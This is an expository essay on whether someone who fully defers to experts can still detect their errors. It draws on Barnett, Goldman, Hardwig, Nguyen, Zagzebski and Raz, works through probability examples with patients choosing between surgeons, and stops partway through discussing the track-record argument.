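# Whether One Can Fully Defer to Experts and Still Detect Their Errors

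## What full deference is, and what it takes to notice an error

Deference to experts (epistemic deference) is the practice of adopting another's opinion because it is theirs, without assessing the reasons for it. A patient who takes a diagnosis on trust defers, and so does an engineer who runs data through a program that someone else wrote. Nearly everyone defers on most subjects, since nobody has time to learn medicine, tax law and structural engineering. Social epistemologists, who study how people come to know things through one another, have mostly asked when deference is reasonable and how much weight an expert's word deserves. A further question is whether someone who has adopted an expert's view completely can still find out that the expert is wrong.

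The word "expert" is commonly used both for people whom the public treats as authorities and for people who have a record of being right, a distinction Worsnip draws in *Deference to Experts*. The question about errors is hardest to answer when the expert has a good record. A source that is right nineteen times in twenty deserves a great deal of trust, but the person relying on it still doesn't know which answers are wrong.

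Full deference means adopting the expert's opinion on every question in some domain and giving one's own judgement there no weight or use. Some philosophers recommend something close to it. On what Worsnip calls the "strong view", a person without expertise should set aside their own judgement entirely and believe whatever the experts say, more or less automatically. Michael Huemer, one of its defenders, goes as far as holding that ordinary people should not even try to evaluate the evidence on publicly disputed issues. (A related doctrine, preemption, holds that an authority's word should replace one's own reasons.)

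### Acting, believing and keeping an estimate

Full deference means acting on the expert's opinion, believing it, and no longer keeping an estimate of one's own. A person can do some of these without the others.

People often act on opinions they don't share. A site engineer who thinks a beam is too thin may order it anyway, because the contract leaves the decision to the designer. If the beam sags, the engineer won't be very surprised.

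Believing an expert while keeping your own estimate is less familiar, and it matters more here. *Six Roles for Inclination* (Barnett 2024) gives a simple example. You work through a mathematics problem and get 3, but the answer in the back of the book is 4. You check your working twice more, still get 3, and can't find a mistake. You conclude that you have probably made one and that the answer is probably 4. You now believe the book, and would bet on 4 if you had to, but you know that your own reasoning still gives 3.

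Barnett calls the leftover state an "inclination" and defines it as a judgement on the evidence about the question itself, setting aside other people's opinions. Jurors do something similar when a judge tells them to disregard a video that the police obtained illegally. They can ask what the remaining evidence supports, even after seeing the video. Likewise, a person's own estimate is the answer they would give on their own evidence before hearing the expert, and with some discipline they can still work it out afterwards.

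A person's own estimate can also change after the expert has spoken, as long as it changes for the right reason. In another of Barnett's cases, a logic student, Ash, learns that a stronger teammate got a different answer. Ash rechecks the proof, finds a slip and now derives the teammate's answer unaided. The disagreement prompted the search, but the new answer rests on the proof. If Ash had only assumed there was a slip somewhere, Ash's belief would have changed but Ash's own estimate would not.

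Bloggers developed the same distinction separately. According to *Independent impression*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a commenter named Rolf Nelson complained in 2008 that there was no accepted term for what each person thinks before taking others' views into account. "Independent impression" was one of several terms proposed. In *Impression track records*, Grace (2017) describes hearing about a friend's project that seemed hopeless, then learning that several people who do similar work are excited about it. Grace's impression is that the project will fail, but Grace's belief, which is the one to bet on, is that it will probably succeed. Grace suggests scoring impressions separately from beliefs, because a record of someone's beliefs mixes their own judgement with that of everyone they listened to. When deciding how much weight to give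 a source, one wants to know how good that source is alone.

No estimate is wholly one's own. In an early comment preserved in the EA Forum entry, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether something he looked up in an encyclopedia would be his impression or merely his belief. But to catch a particular expert's errors, an estimate needs to be free only of that expert's influence and of whatever misled the expert.

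### Outputs without the model

An expert model is the body of assumptions and reasoning, in a person or a machine, that produces an expert's opinions. Someone who defers to the expert usually sees only the opinions. That is enough until a new observation comes in, because the opinions alone don't show how to revise them.

Suppose two builders, Anna and Ben, each tell a client that there is an 80% chance a house will be ready by June. Anna gave her timber supplier a 10% chance of going bankrupt, with a 35% chance of finishing by June if it did and 85% if it didn't, and 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.80. Ben already has the timber, so his estimate doesn't depend on the supplier. If the client then learns that the supplier has gone bankrupt, Anna's estimate should fall to 35% and Ben's should stay at 80%. A client who was told only "80%" can't tell which of these responses is right.

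The client is no better able to notice an error when June arrives. If the house is late, Anna can check which of her assumptions failed and correct it for next time, but the client learns only that an 80% forecast turned out wrong, which should happen about one time in five.

One remedy is to ask the builder again, which is often sensible. But this takes time and requires an available expert who understands what the client has seen. It also yields another output, although a conversation with a human expert can at least uncover part of the expert's model. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people can partly reconstruct a human expert's reasoning because they share a framework with the expert, and that many opaque machine-learning systems don't allow this. Lange's example is a doctor who adopts a diagnostic system's verdict without knowing which features of the case weighed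 most heavily in it. If that doctor also stops reasoning about the diagnosis, the doctor no longer has a working model of the patient.

### What can reveal an error

A term from probability theory makes the problem exact. One piece of evidence screens off another when, once one knows the first, the second tells nothing more about the question. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, takes the idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and states it in two conditions. C screens off the support that B gives to A if

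- Pr(A | B) > Pr(A), so that B taken alone is evidence for A, and
- Pr(A | B and C) = Pr(A | C), so that B makes no difference to someone who already knows C.

Weatherson gives the example of a detective with a suspect. Fingerprints at the scene are evidence of guilt because they are evidence that the suspect was there. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there when the crime took place, the fingerprints add no further evidence of guilt.

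An expert's report can screen off one's own evidence, just as knowing that a suspect was at the scene screens off the fingerprints found there. Suppose a doctor examines a patient's rash and weighs it properly in making a diagnosis. The rash is evidence about the disease, but the diagnosis already takes it into account, so a patient who adjusts the diagnosis because of the rash counts it twice. The diagnosis doesn't screen off a second rash that appears the next morning, because the doctor hasn't seen it. Nor does it screen off the first rash if the doctor misread it.

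(Even the favourable case has complications. *A puzzle about experts, evidential screening-off and conditionalization*, an article in the journal *Episteme*, shows that treating an expert's degree of belief as screening off whatever the expert knows for certain sometimes has very odd consequences. On the article's account, rejecting the principle means giving up either deference to expert opinion or the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence.)

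To notice that a report may be wrong is to lose confidence in it because of something one has learned. Call that thing X, and let W be the proposition that the report is wrong. X can lower one's confidence only if Pr(W | report and X) is greater than Pr(W | report). If the report screens off X, the two are equal. So one can notice an error only through something that bears on the truth and that the report does not screen off. By definition, a person who defers fully treats everything else in the domain as though the report had screened it off. Nothing else in the domain can then lower that person's confidence in the report, even when it should.

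Experts catch many of their own mistakes, and a full deferrer, who adopts everything the expert thinks, will adopt the corrections too. But the expert is the one who notices these errors, and a full deferrer will never notice an error that the expert doesn't.

Another reply is that someone who fully defers can still notice contradictions. If an expert gives 3 for a sum on Monday and 4 for the same sum on Tuesday, logic alone shows that at least one answer is wrong. But it does not show which one, and checking for contradictions does not reveal an error if the expert gives the same wrong answer every day.

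The most serious reply is that full deference covers only a domain, so evidence from outside the domain remains available. A patient who defers on all of medicine still knows whether the pain has gone. This is independent feedback, meaning information about the truth that does not come through the expert or share the expert's errors. Whether a patient who defers fully may use it depends on where the domain ends. If "is the treatment working?" is a medical question and the doctor says yes, the patient cannot treat continuing pain as a reason for doubt. If the patient is the one to judge that question, then the patient was not deferring on everything that mattered. In either case, a patient who notices the error does so by using judgement that the doctor's opinion did not replace.

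### A thousand questions

Some invented numbers show how much an own estimate can do, even a poor one. Take 1,000 yes/no questions. The expert is right on 95% of them and one's own estimate on 70%. Assume that the two are independent, so that one's own estimate is right 70% of the time whether or not the expert is. Then:

- both are right on 0.95 × 0.70 × 1,000 = 665 questions;
- the expert alone is right on 0.95 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 285;
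- one's own estimate alone is right on 0.05 × 0.70 × 1,000 = 35;
- both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 15.

The two answers differ on 285 + 35 = 320 questions, and the expert is right on 285 of those, or 89%. So in any single disagreement, one should keep believing the expert. Someone who always does this is right on 950 of the 1,000 questions, while someone who always follows their own estimate is right on 700.

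The expert has made 50 errors, however, and 35 of them are among the 320 disagreements. Suppose we can settle any question for certain, but it is impractical to do this for all of them. Checking only the disagreements would expose those 35 errors, and correcting them would raise the score from 950 to 985. Checking 320 questions at random would expose about 16 errors. The other 15 errors are among the 680 agreements, where nothing distinguishes them from correct answers.

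Keeping the estimate did not reduce accuracy at all, because it was used only to decide where to look, not what to believe. Someone can believe an expert on every question and still use their own judgement in this way. Full deference rules this out, because it gives one's own judgement no use.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, as a few variations show.

| One's own estimate | Disagreements | Expert errors among them |
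|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, independently of the expert | 320 | 35 |
| A coin toss | 500 | 25 |
| Right 70% of the time, but wrong wherever the expert is wrong | 250 | 0 |
| A copy of the expert's answer | 0 | 0 |

Answering by coin toss produces many disagreements, but the expert is wrong in 5% of them, the same rate as among all 1,000 questions, so checking them is no better than checking questions at random. The third row is worse. The person is as accurate as before and disagrees with the expert 250 times, but checking those disagreements finds no errors by the expert. Their errors are correlated, meaning that the two go wrong on the same questions, perhaps because those questions are the hard ones or because both learned from the same faulty textbook.

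Barnett illustrates this with Ash's logic team, whose five members vote on each answer. Violet, the best member, is right 90% of the time, and the other four, including Ash, are each right 75% of the time. If everyone copies Violet, the team is right 90% of the time. If they all vote on their own working, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. But if Violet errs only on advanced problems that Ash can't solve either, Ash's separate vote can't help correct Violet's errors, and Ash would do better to copy.

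With copying, in the last row, the disagreements vanish. The expert's report screens off the copied estimate completely, since anyone who knows the report can predict the estimate. Worsnip cites Alvin Goldman's phrase for such a source, an "undiscriminating reflector", which adds no weight to what it reflects. The 50 errors remain, and random checks could find some of them, given independent feedback. *Epistemic deference*, a short note, recommends picking a random part of the expert's argument and going through it more thoroughly than the rest. But the copier has no reason to check one question before another, and perhaps no reason to check at all, because agreement with the expert on all 1,000 questions looks like an excellent record to the copier.

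### Three copies of one bit

Engineers faced the same problem in a form simple enough to solve exactly. A computer stores information as bits, each 0 or 1, and a fault can flip a bit to the wrong value. An old defence is to keep three copies of each bit and take the majority value. The mathematician John von Neumann studied a component that does this, the "majority organ". His *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) treated error as an essential part of how such machines work, as important to their design as the intended logic.

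Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, derived the basic formula. If each of three units works with probability R, and they fail independently, the majority is right when none fails (probability R³) or when exactly one does (3R²(1 − R)). The sum is 3R² − 2R³. For copies that each flip with probability 1%, R is 0.99 and the formula gives 0.9997. The majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, so the vote has cut the error rate by a factor of more than thirty. (When R is below one half, as Lyons and Vanderkulk point out, voting brings no improvement.)

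The vote also makes errors detectable. The copies differ in about 3% of cases, which shows that at least one has flipped. An error goes undetected only when all three flip, which happens one time in a million.

If the flip happens before the copying, the original is wrong with probability 1%, and the machine makes three faithful copies of it. The vote is then always unanimous, and it is wrong 1% of the time, the same as a single bit. Adding copies doesn't help, because they all match the original. Lyons and Vanderkulk analyzed a hardware version in which one timing generator drives every set of triplicated units. The reliability of the whole is the generator's reliability multiplied by that of the voted units, so it can never exceed the generator's. When many people take a belief from one expert, they are like copies made after the flip, and a poll of them measures how faithfully they copied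 the expert.

Outside such examples, people aren't given the percentages. A patient choosing between doctors doesn't know how often either is wrong, and a radiologist working with diagnostic software may not know how much the software's answer has already influenced their own. When a trusted program has a sign error, or biologists repeat a wrong chromosome count for decades, the questions are what the people relying on it could have checked without going through the source, what they couldn't, and what finally exposed the mistake. When a research community defers to its leading thinkers, the question is how many separate estimates remain behind the apparent agreement. Formal rules for adopting a forecaster's probabilities, and the philosophical case for letting an expert's judgment replace one's own reasons, raise the question of whether full deference could be rational despite these difficulties.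 When AI agents judge their own conclusions, the expert and the checker are the same system, so it remains an open question where an error shared by both could show up.

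## A patient choosing between doctors without knowing medicine

The problem of choosing a doctor without knowing medicine is at least as old as Plato. A patient who means to defer to a doctor must first pick one. If telling a good doctor from a bad one takes medical knowledge, the patient can't do it, and can't find out later that the choice was a mistake.

### Plato's argument about the false doctor

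In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates and Critias try to define temperance. Critias takes it to be a kind of self-knowledge, a "science of science" that covers what knowledge is and where it is lacking. Such a science would be very useful, because people who had it would attempt only what they understood and leave everything else to those who knew. Socrates asks whether someone with this general knowledge, but no medicine, could tell a doctor from a pretender.

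1. People know health through medicine and harmony through music. General knowledge about knowledge is neither of these, so at most it shows that a man knows something, not what he knows.
2. Medicine differs from other sciences by its subject, which is health and disease.
3. Anyone testing a doctor must therefore look at cases of health and disease, and ask whether what the doctor says about them is true and what the doctor does is right.
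4. Nobody can judge either of these things without knowing medicine.
5. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from an impostor.

Socrates adds that in every craft, as in medicine, only a practitioner can recognise another practitioner. General knowledge about knowledge may still help people examine others in subjects they have learnt themselves, but it doesn't help a patient who hasn't learnt medicine.

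The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. That step is plausible when the doctor speaks, since a patient can't judge whether a fever comes from the liver. It is much less plausible on Friday if the doctor said the fever would break by Thursday. Socrates and Critias don't consider whether the passage of time could let people who aren't doctors check a doctor's claims.

### Believing a doctor whose reasons one cannot judge

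In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig accepted that patients mostly can't check their doctors, but argued that patients may still rationally believe them. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat was premature ventricular contraction, without having the evidence for either. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them.

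A patient who believes a doctor's diagnosis hasn't done the inquiry that supports it and may not be capable of doing it. The patient can't assess the doctor's reasons and may not even understand them, but can still have good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons for the diagnosis, for example because the doctor has carried out the long and systematic inquiry that the question requires. Hardwig holds that this is enough to make the patient's belief rational. Otherwise, he argues, most people in any complex society would hold many irrational beliefs, and they would become less rational as the society's knowledge grew.

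Hardwig also claimed that B's reasons are not evidence for p itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues against this claim, and Worsnip reports that recent work has moved away from it because the claim relies on too narrow a notion of evidence. In terms of probability, the critics seem right. If a diagnosis is more likely to be true given that a reliable doctor made it, the doctor's word is evidence for it. What remains of Hardwig's point is that this evidence is secondhand and depends on someone along the chain having looked at the patient or the data.

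Hardwig concedes that a layperson who asks the right questions may spot a few quacks, but only the more obvious ones. To confirm a suspicion that a doctor is incompetent, a patient would generally have to know what doctors know. The patient can ask other doctors, but must then rely on them to vouch for the first. Hardwig also grants that when even the best experts disagree, the layperson has no method for deciding between them. He thinks the patient should then suspend belief or, if that isn't possible, choose on some admittedly nonrational basis. In his view, the patient should not make their own diagnosis, even after reading up on the problem.

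A patient may raise objections, but the doctor decides whether they are any good. Hardwig says that the layperson may have to accept that an objection fails "even though it still seems good to him". The patient is then like the student who still gets 3 when the book says 4. Hardwig finds no further use for the objection, but the patient can take it to another doctor, who may not share the first one's mistake.

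Hardwig does allow laypeople to reject an expert's word on personal grounds, for instance because the expert is lying, stands to gain from the answer or is covering for colleagues. These grounds matter more to laypeople than to other experts, because a patient can't test a biased doctor's argument directly, as a colleague could, and can only accept or reject it.

### Two doctors who disagree

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up the case for which Hardwig had no method. A novice hears two experts contradict each other and wants to know which one to trust more. (How completely to believe the chosen expert is a separate question.) The novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use, and can't become an expert in time. Goldman compares the novice to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really there and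 how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on experts and discusses five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give;
- the agreement of other experts;
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including the bodies that award credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Suppose that a patient with back pain has seen two surgeons. Dr. Lin recommends an operation and Dr. Costa says that it won't help.

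The patient can't judge most of what either surgeon says about discs and nerves. Goldman calls statements "esoteric" if a novice can't tell whether they are true, and "exoteric" if a novice can check them. The patient usually can't reason from a surgeon's premises to the conclusion, because too many of the premises are esoteric. But the patient can see whether each surgeon has an answer to the other's points. If Dr. Costa always does and Dr. Lin never does, the best explanation may be that Dr. Costa knows more. This comparison can expose someone who hasn't kept up with the subject, but it fails when the weaker expert is the better talker. Goldman warns that well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled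 debaters too.

A doctor's willingness to say "I don't know" may be a better sign than fluency. Skipper (2020), in *The Humility Heuristic*, gives the idea a precise form. Let T be the event that an adviser asserts p, and U the event that the adviser admits not knowing the answer to some other question. Skipper's claim is that Pr(p | T and U) > Pr(p | T). It holds whenever three conditions are met:

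- Pr(T | not p and U) < Pr(T | not p), so that advisers who admit ignorance are less prone to assert p when it is false;
- Pr(p | U) ≥ Pr(p), so that the admission is not itself evidence against p;
- Pr(T | U) ≥ Pr(T), so that the admission doesn't make the adviser less likely to assert p.

The proof uses Bayes's theorem: Pr(not p | T and U) = Pr(T | not p and U) × Pr(not p | U) / Pr(T | U). Compared with the same formula without U, the first factor is smaller, the second is no larger and the denominator is no smaller, so the chance that the adviser is wrong falls. The proof doesn't show how much it falls, and the effect may be slight. The effect disappears if bluffers learn that patients like modesty, because the first condition then fails.

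Goldman treats a degree or licence as a form of agreement by other experts, since certifying bodies pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accepted the propositions that those bodies consider fundamental. A licence is therefore a fairly good way to rule out Plato's impostor, who has no training at all. It can't reveal the examiners' own mistakes, because candidates get marks for repeating them. Nor does it help the patient choose when both surgeons are licensed. Levy observes that both sides in long-running public disputes usually include people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, an ally of the campaigners whom historians have called "merchants of doubt", had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

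A patient can often find out about a doctor's interests without knowing any medicine. A surgeon who is paid for each operation has a reason to recommend one. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues reviewed published reports on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If 95% of company-sponsored studies avoid an unfavourable conclusion, another that does so is only weak evidence for the drug. The difference doesn't prove that the company-sponsored conclusions were wrong, because companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs.

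This check works best when only one of the two experts has something to gain. If Dr. Costa runs a physiotherapy clinic, both do, and the patient is no closer to choosing between them. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what to do when all the experts may be biased, or when we can't tell which of them are, and suggests that we are often in this situation. A bias shared by a whole profession is even harder to see, because the colleagues a patient would ask for confirmation have it too.

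### When another doctor's agreement adds nothing

The patient might now ask more surgeons and go with the majority. Goldman's best-known argument shows when this is a mistake.

Let H be the claim that the operation will help. Let L stand for "Dr. Lin believes H" and M for "Dr. Moss, a colleague, believes H". The strength of a piece of evidence for H is its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if H is true, divided by how probable it is if H is false. For Dr. Lin's opinion alone the ratio is

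Pr(L | H) / Pr(L | not H).

For the two opinions together it is Pr(L and M | H) / Pr(L and M | not H), which the rules of probability let us rewrite as

[Pr(L | H) / Pr(L | not H)] × [Pr(M | L and H) / Pr(M | L and not H)].

The second bracket measures what Dr. Moss adds. If Dr. Moss believes whatever Dr. Lin believes, both probabilities in that bracket are 1, whether or not the operation would help. The bracket therefore equals 1, and the total is the same as for Dr. Lin alone. Goldman's example is a guru whose slavish followers hold the same beliefs as the guru. They are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no further evidence, even if there are a thousand of them.

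The bracket equals 1 whenever Dr. Moss is just as likely to go along with Dr. Lin when H is false as when it is true, even if Dr. Moss doesn't copy Dr. Lin every time. Goldman's phrase "non-discriminating reflector" covers both copying every time and copying only sometimes under this condition. In both cases, Dr. Lin's opinion screens off Dr. Moss's.

Some invented numbers show the difference that discrimination makes. Suppose Dr. Lin would believe H 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 4. A patient who starts at even odds and learns only that Dr. Lin believes H should then be 80% confident in H. The table shows what happens when Dr. Moss agrees.

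| How Dr. Moss forms an opinion | Chance of agreeing with Dr. Lin if H is true | Chance of agreeing if H is false | Combined ratio | Patient's confidence in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Dr. Lin | 100% | 100% | 4 | 80% |
| Goes along with Dr. Lin 40% of the time regardless | 40% | 40% | 4 | 80% |
| Goes critically through Dr. Lin's reasons | 90% | 60% | 6 | 86% |
| Examines the patient separately | 80% | 20% | 16 | 94% |

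A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose ten surgeons follow Dr. Lin in recommending the operation, while Dr. Costa and one surgeon who examined the patient separately advise against it. If Dr. Costa and that surgeon are each as reliable as Dr. Lin, and the two camps reached their views independently, Dr. Lin's opinion is 4 to 1 evidence for the operation and the two opposing opinions are together 16 to 1 evidence against it. The combined odds are 4 to 1 against, so the patient should be only 20% confident that the operation will help, even though eleven of the thirteen surgeons recommend it.

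Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general, and that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is sound when the second bracket equals 1, so its practical relevance depends on how often that happens, and it may not happen even for a follower. If the patient isn't sure how good Dr. Lin is, and Dr. Moss is known for following only good surgeons, then Dr. Moss's decision to follow Dr. Lin is evidence that Dr. Lin is good. Jennifer Lackey, whom Worsnip cites, adds that real experts are rarely mere followers, since they do some checking of one another's work before passing it on.

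But the patient has to know which kind of colleague Dr. Moss is. Goldman doesn't think a novice can assume independence, because people in the same field have often learned from the same teachers. Levy adds that a good deal of dependence is healthy, because no scientist could work without relying on others. The right amount differs between fields, and only an insider can judge it.

The patient also needs more than experts who don't influence one another. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is better evidence, but Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, found a gap in it. Experts who influence one another agree more often, and the extra agreements could be on true claims or on false ones. Dellsén's proof assumes that more and less autonomous groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true, which puts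 all the extra agreement on false claims. If the groups are instead equally likely to agree on a claim when it is false, agreement among the less autonomous experts is better evidence. Wright thinks autonomy helps because experts with different skills and knowledge can criticise a claim from different sides. Ten identical experts who work separately are more like one expert who checks the same evidence ten times. On this view, the patient may learn more from a rehabilitation specialist than from another surgeon who trained with Dr. Lin.

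### Claims that anyone can check later

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. They also supply an answer to Plato's fourth step, because whether it takes an expert to judge a claim can depend on when one tries to judge it. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 only people with astronomical training could assess it, but on the day itself anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to. If a person's predictions of this kind keep coming true, onlookers can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the person knows something they don't.

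Similarly, someone who doesn't know how to fix an air conditioner can tell when it is running again. Such a success is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend, so credentials have better support than the examiners' own opinion.

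A patient can feel some results of treatment, and these give independent feedback even after the patient has chosen a doctor. Suppose the patient believes Dr. Lin, has the operation and is in just as much pain six months later. The pain is evidence about whether Dr. Lin was right, even given Dr. Lin's confidence before the operation. The patient will learn more from it if Dr. Lin said in advance what to expect by then, because a disappointing result is otherwise easy to explain away.

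Even so, one recovery proves little. Goldman specifies that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones do, and a single patient can't see that. If 60% of people with this kind of back pain recover within a year without treatment, a useless treatment will appear to work 60% of the time. Suppose one doctor uses that treatment and another uses a good one, with which 80% of patients recover. If a patient asks ten former patients of each doctor, there is about a 22% chance that the useless treatment will do at least as well as the good one.

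Levy raises a further difficulty with an example about cars. If your new brake pads work well, you know your mechanic is good at fitting brake pads, but you don't know whether the old ones needed replacing. Dr. Lin and Dr. Costa disagree about this sort of question. Several patients' recoveries after surgery may show that Dr. Lin operates well, but finding out whether they needed surgery requires comparing them with similar patients who didn't have it. That takes a proper study, which the patient choosing between the doctors will probably need an expert to interpret. Goldman accepts that novices will only occasionally know the track records of the experts they are choosing between.

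### Fields that outsiders cannot test

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks which whole fields outsiders can test. Some are "obvious", meaning that outsiders can judge the results. They can test someone who claims to be an expert axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing at a target. Few outsiders can follow what aeronautical engineers say, but planes rarely crash, so outsiders have reason to trust the field and its licences. In "subtle" fields, probably including particle physics, it takes expertise to tell good results from bad. But nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works, so outsiders can trust the engineers and, through them, the physicists. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this "indirect calibration".

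Distrust can spread along the same links. In Nguyen's *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, an outsider trusts an imaginary field called Jungian macroeconomics until all the fields that draw on it begin to fail their own tests. The outsider can then come to distrust it without understanding its theory. Outsiders can detect errors this way, but only crudely, because the failures don't show which of the field's claims is false.

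Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if it is both subtle and cut off from every testable field. The most likely candidates are morality, art, and perhaps philosophy. In such a field, Plato's fourth step is true. The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral experts are therefore useless, since novices can't identify them and experts don't need them. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice are between novice and expert. If an adviser keeps producing arguments that change your mind on reflection, or a friend keeps pointing out things in paintings that you had missed, you have reason to think they are better at the subject than you are.

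You choose an adviser using your own judgement. If your moral judgement is bad, you will tend to pick advisers whose moral judgement is also bad, and their agreement will make matters worse. Nguyen calls this a "runaway echo chamber", and it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Because the person and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes, comparing their answers won't expose the adviser's errors.

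Patients can often check medicine's results for themselves, because they can tell whether they are better. Some treatments are harder to check than others. A patient can see whether a broken arm has healed, but someone who takes a pill to prevent a stroke and doesn't have one can't tell whether the pill made any difference. That patient has to rely on trials that other people ran.

### Whether the checks can support trust

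Levy proposes giving up the search for a method by which novices can choose between experts. On Levy's account, people do use Goldman's five checks, but only to extend trust they already have. One person believes a doctor because the doctor works at a university that person trusts. Another person, who trusts different institutions, chooses a different doctor in the same way. Telling the second person to check credentials more carefully won't help. To use the checks without relying on existing trust, a novice would have to settle questions that take expertise, such as whether a consensus formed in the right way or whether funding has distorted the results. Levy would rather improve the signals people rely on, much as trade associations and regulation helped buyers who could no longer go by a seller's personal reputation.

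Much of Levy's evidence comes from long public disputes over climate change and COVID policy, where some campaigners deliberately imitate the marks of expertise. Levy also gives a reason to think such disputes are unusual: where a track record is easy to read, people have already used it to settle the dispute. If so, the disputes that persist are the ones the checks couldn't settle, and they are a poor guide to how often the checks work. A mechanic whose repairs don't last loses customers without any public controversy. Similarly, a patient can tell that their back still hurts without trusting any institution. But Levy's pessimism does fit the day the patient has to choose between Dr. Lin and Dr. Costa, when both have licences, both argue well and there is no result to look at yet.

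Worsnip uses "expert" in two senses. It can mean a recognised authority, who is easy to find but doesn't always deserve deference, or someone who is reliably right, who deserves deference but is hard to find. Worsnip tentatively suggests, as a compromise, treating recognised authorities as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. A patient would then start with licensed doctors and stay alert for such reasons. But a patient who picks Dr. Lin and then defers to Dr. Lin on every medical question, including whether the operation has worked, can no longer detect those reasons.

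## The proposal that an authority's word should replace one's own reasons

A patient who has chosen a doctor still has to decide how fully to believe what the doctor says. In a 2012 book, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski held that the patient should adopt the doctor's belief and stop relying on any other reasons about the matter. Her view, known as preemption, is the clearest philosophical case for nearly full deference.

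### What preemption requires

Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics who had used it to explain how commands give people reasons to act. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, quotes her thesis that an authority's belief gives me a reason to share it, and that this reason "replaces my other reasons" on the matter instead of adding to them. Suppose the patient has read an encouraging article about back surgery and has a neighbour who got better without it. If Dr. Lin believes that the operation will help, the patient should believe it because Dr. Lin does, and should no longer count the article or the neighbour's recovery as reasons.

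Zagzebski allows the patient to remember these things. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red traffic light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. The driver still knows about being in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but doesn't weigh either fact.

On Zagzebski's account, I am justified in treating someone as an authority when I conscientiously judge one of two things:

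- that I am more likely to get a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what they believe than by working it out myself;
- that I am more likely to form a belief that will survive my own conscientious reflection if I believe what they believe.

"Conscientiously" means using one's faculties as well as one can to find the truth. The person who defers makes both judgements, and so can make them sincerely and still pick a bad authority.

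Preemption is slightly weaker than full deference. It stops people from basing a belief on their own reasons, but it doesn't clearly stop them from using those reasons to decide what to check. A student who gets 3 when the book's answer is 4 could believe 4 solely because the book gives that answer and still ask a teacher to look at the problem.

### The track-record argument

In many everyday cases, thinking for oneself seems to add nothing. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) imagines Luna, whose chemist friend tells her the molecular formula of caffeine. If Luna tried to derive it herself, she would be much more likely to bungle the measurements than to improve on her friend's answer. Lackey, who sets out the case for preemption before attacking it, gives an example about bias. If I know that I am bad at recognising sexist remarks and that a colleague is good at it, I should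 not weigh the colleague's word against my own impressions, because the same prejudice may affect how I weigh them.

Raz generalizes the point with his track-record argument. Suppose I am wrong more often than the authority on some range of questions. I make up my own mind first, and whenever we disagree I give the authority's answer some extra weight. Where this changes my mind, my error rate falls to the authority's, but where it doesn't, my error rate stays higher. I can therefore match the authority's error rate only by giving way every time we disagree.

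Take again the 1,000 yes/no questions, on which the expert is right 950 times, including in 285 of the 320 disagreements. Suppose someone keeps their own answer in 100 of the disagreements, chosen at random, and defers on everything else. The expert is right on about 89 of those 100 and the person on about 11, so the person's total falls from 950 to about 950 − 89 + 11 = 872. Each override lowers their expected total by about 0.78 right answers.

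Raz assumes that no other relevant information is available. Suppose instead that the person can pick out in advance 100 questions on which they do better than the expert, perhaps about which movements bring on their own back pain. The person is right on 90% of these and the expert on 70%, while the expert's overall score remains 950 out of 1,000. If the person answers those 100 questions alone and defers on the rest, they are right on 950 − 70 + 90 = 970.

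But the person has to be more accurate than the expert on these questions, and feeling certain doesn't guarantee that. If they answer 100 questions themselves because they feel certain, and get 80 right where the expert would get 95, their total falls to 935.

| Policy | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the expert | 950 |
| Override the expert in 100 disagreements chosen at random | 872 |
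| Answer for oneself on 100 questions where one does better | 970 |
| Answer for oneself on 100 questions where one only feels surer | 935 |

For yes/no questions the condition is simple, since exactly one party to a disagreement is right. Overriding the expert on a class of questions C pays only if

Pr(own answer is right | the two disagree and the question is in C) > 1/2.

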